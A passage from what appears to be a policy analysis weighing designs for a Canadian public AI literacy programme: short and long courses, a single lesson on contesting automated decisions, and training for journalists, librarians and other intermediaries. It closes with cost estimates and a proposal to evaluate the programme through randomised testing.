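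The course has a quarter as many learners as the short one, so its efficiency rate has to be four times as high, or 10%, to match it. It can reach that only if practice works, and there is some evidence that it does. In the climate experiment, Maertens and colleagues had some people read the warning again after eight days. Three weeks later, these people had an advantage of 0.48 standard deviations over those who had never read it, compared with 0.28 for those who had read it once. The difference between one reading and two could be chance, but people who had read it twice clearly remembered more. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment with a 15-minute game, in which the benefit wore off within two months but lasted for three when researchers tested people repeatedly. The tests seem to have acted as practice.

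**One narrow lesson for everyone.** A government could teach a single point, such as how to find out whether a machine made a decision about you and how to ask a person to review it. The lesson would take five or ten minutes and could go out with tax letters or voting guides. This example assumes that 10 million people receive it, at C$1.30 each, that 40% read it, and that 2% of those readers can still apply it a year later. That would leave 80,000 lasting learners. If 5% of them act on the lesson, the total is 4,000 people. The 5% is half the earlier rate because these learners did not choose to study the subject.

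The 80,000 would have learned one thing, and most could not pass the wider test, so they are not equivalent to the 25,000 from the public course. But a council could print a narrow lesson on the letter that tells somebody an automated system has refused their claim. People would then get the lesson when they needed it instead of having to remember it for a year, an advantage the arithmetic leaves out. This follows the advice from research on financial education to teach people shortly before a decision. The lesson would help people challenge decisions about themselves much more than it would help them judge a law on advanced AI.

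**Intensive teaching for a few thousand intermediaries.** The same money could pay for 4,000 local journalists, librarians, union representatives, councillors and legislators' staff to study for a week and return for updates, at C$3,250 each. Their jobs give them reasons to learn and opportunities to practise. The example assumes that 40% (1,600 people) become lasting learners and that half of those (800) use what they learned in public work within a year.

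| Design | People taught | Lasting learners | Lasting learners as a share of electors | People who act | One elector in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-minute course | 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 0.09% | 2,500 | 11,200 |
| 20-hour course with updates | 250,000 | 31,250 | 0.11% | 3,125 | 9,000 |
| One narrow lesson | 10,000,000 | 80,000, on one point | 0.29% | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Intermediaries | 4,000 | 1,600 | 0.006% | 800 | 35,000 |

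Every number behind the three redesigns except the budget is an assumption. The results for the two courses and the narrow lesson are so close that a small change in any of these assumptions would change their ranking, so this table is not a sound basis for choosing among those three.

The intermediaries come last because the table counts people. One journalist who asks who paid for a safety test may inform 50,000 readers, and one parliamentary researcher may change the wording of a bill. Counting decisions would be fairer. In Brazil, teaching mayors about research on tax letters made their towns about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. If the 4,000 intermediaries each came from a different office and the same effect held, about 400 offices would change one practice. That estimate is optimistic for AI, where most changes would meet more opposition.

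Training intermediaries also relies less on the weakest number in the forecast, which is how much a busy adult remembers a year after 90 minutes online, because intermediaries study for longer and use the material at work. On the present evidence, training intermediaries is the best of the four designs for overseeing advanced AI, and the narrow lesson is the best for helping people contest decisions about themselves. The 90-minute course is easier to justify as an introduction that leads interested people to something longer.

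Technology companies already sponsor training for intermediaries. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers founded an academy to train teachers in AI, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as partners. The academy plans to offer free courses to all 1.8 million of the union's members, according to Education International's *United States* (2025). Teachers are good intermediaries because they reach so many families, and a union has its own reasons to stand up to technology companies. But the partners make the products teachers will assess, so public funding would be safer.

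### What the programme should measure

Amii describes its experience in terms of reach, including 1.3 million learners worldwide and 1,132 schools. These figures cannot improve the forecast above, because its most uncertain number is how much people learn and retain. A programme could measure that by testing learners against a set standard before it starts, when it ends and a year later, and comparing their results with those of a group that didn't take part.

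Some people will already be able to pass the test when they enrol. If 10% of enrolees meet the standard at the start and 12% meet it a year later, at most 2% passed because of the course. Organisers should therefore measure a baseline by testing a random sample of people when they register, before they see any of the material.

The programme should test whether people can apply what they know to a case, and somebody other than the course provider should write and mark the test. The results in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* suggest that end-of-unit quizzes are a poor substitute. The organisers should publish the pass mark and what the questions will cover before they have any results.

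Public understanding of AI will probably rise during the year with or without a course. To measure the course's own effect, the organisers can offer it to a random half of those who register and ask the others to wait a year. Canada has an unusually good opportunity to do this because Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada planned to start the public course through community organisations and open it to everyone later. If officials chose at random which organisations went first, the towns still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

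Assigning people at random matters because existing groups may differ from the start. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, the school assigned pupils to the AI workshop by class timetable, so the researchers could not rule out that one group was already better at science.

The pupils in that study took their test only two days after the workshop. The programme's organisers should retest everyone in the sample after a year, including those who dropped out. A year is long enough for the technology to change and for people to forget what they learned or get a few chances to act on it. The retest should ask about civic actions in enough detail for the organisers to check some of the answers.

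The trial would need a manageable number of people. Suppose 10% of the comparison group pass after a year and 12.5% of those offered the course do, which is the gain the forecast predicts. Allowing for drop-outs, the organisers would need to start with about 3,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying all 7,200 people C$40 each to take both tests would cost C$288,000, or about 2% of the initiative's budget. Detecting a smaller gain, from 10% to 11%, would take nearly six times as many people.

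The results would replace the forecast's most uncertain assumption with a measurement. A gain of five percentage points would double the forecast, from 25,000 to 50,000 lasting learners per million people enrolled. If the two groups did equally well, the true gain could still be as high as about 1.7 percentage points, or 17,000 lasting learners per million. Even that is below the forecast, so the government would have good reason to try another design before enrolling the next million.
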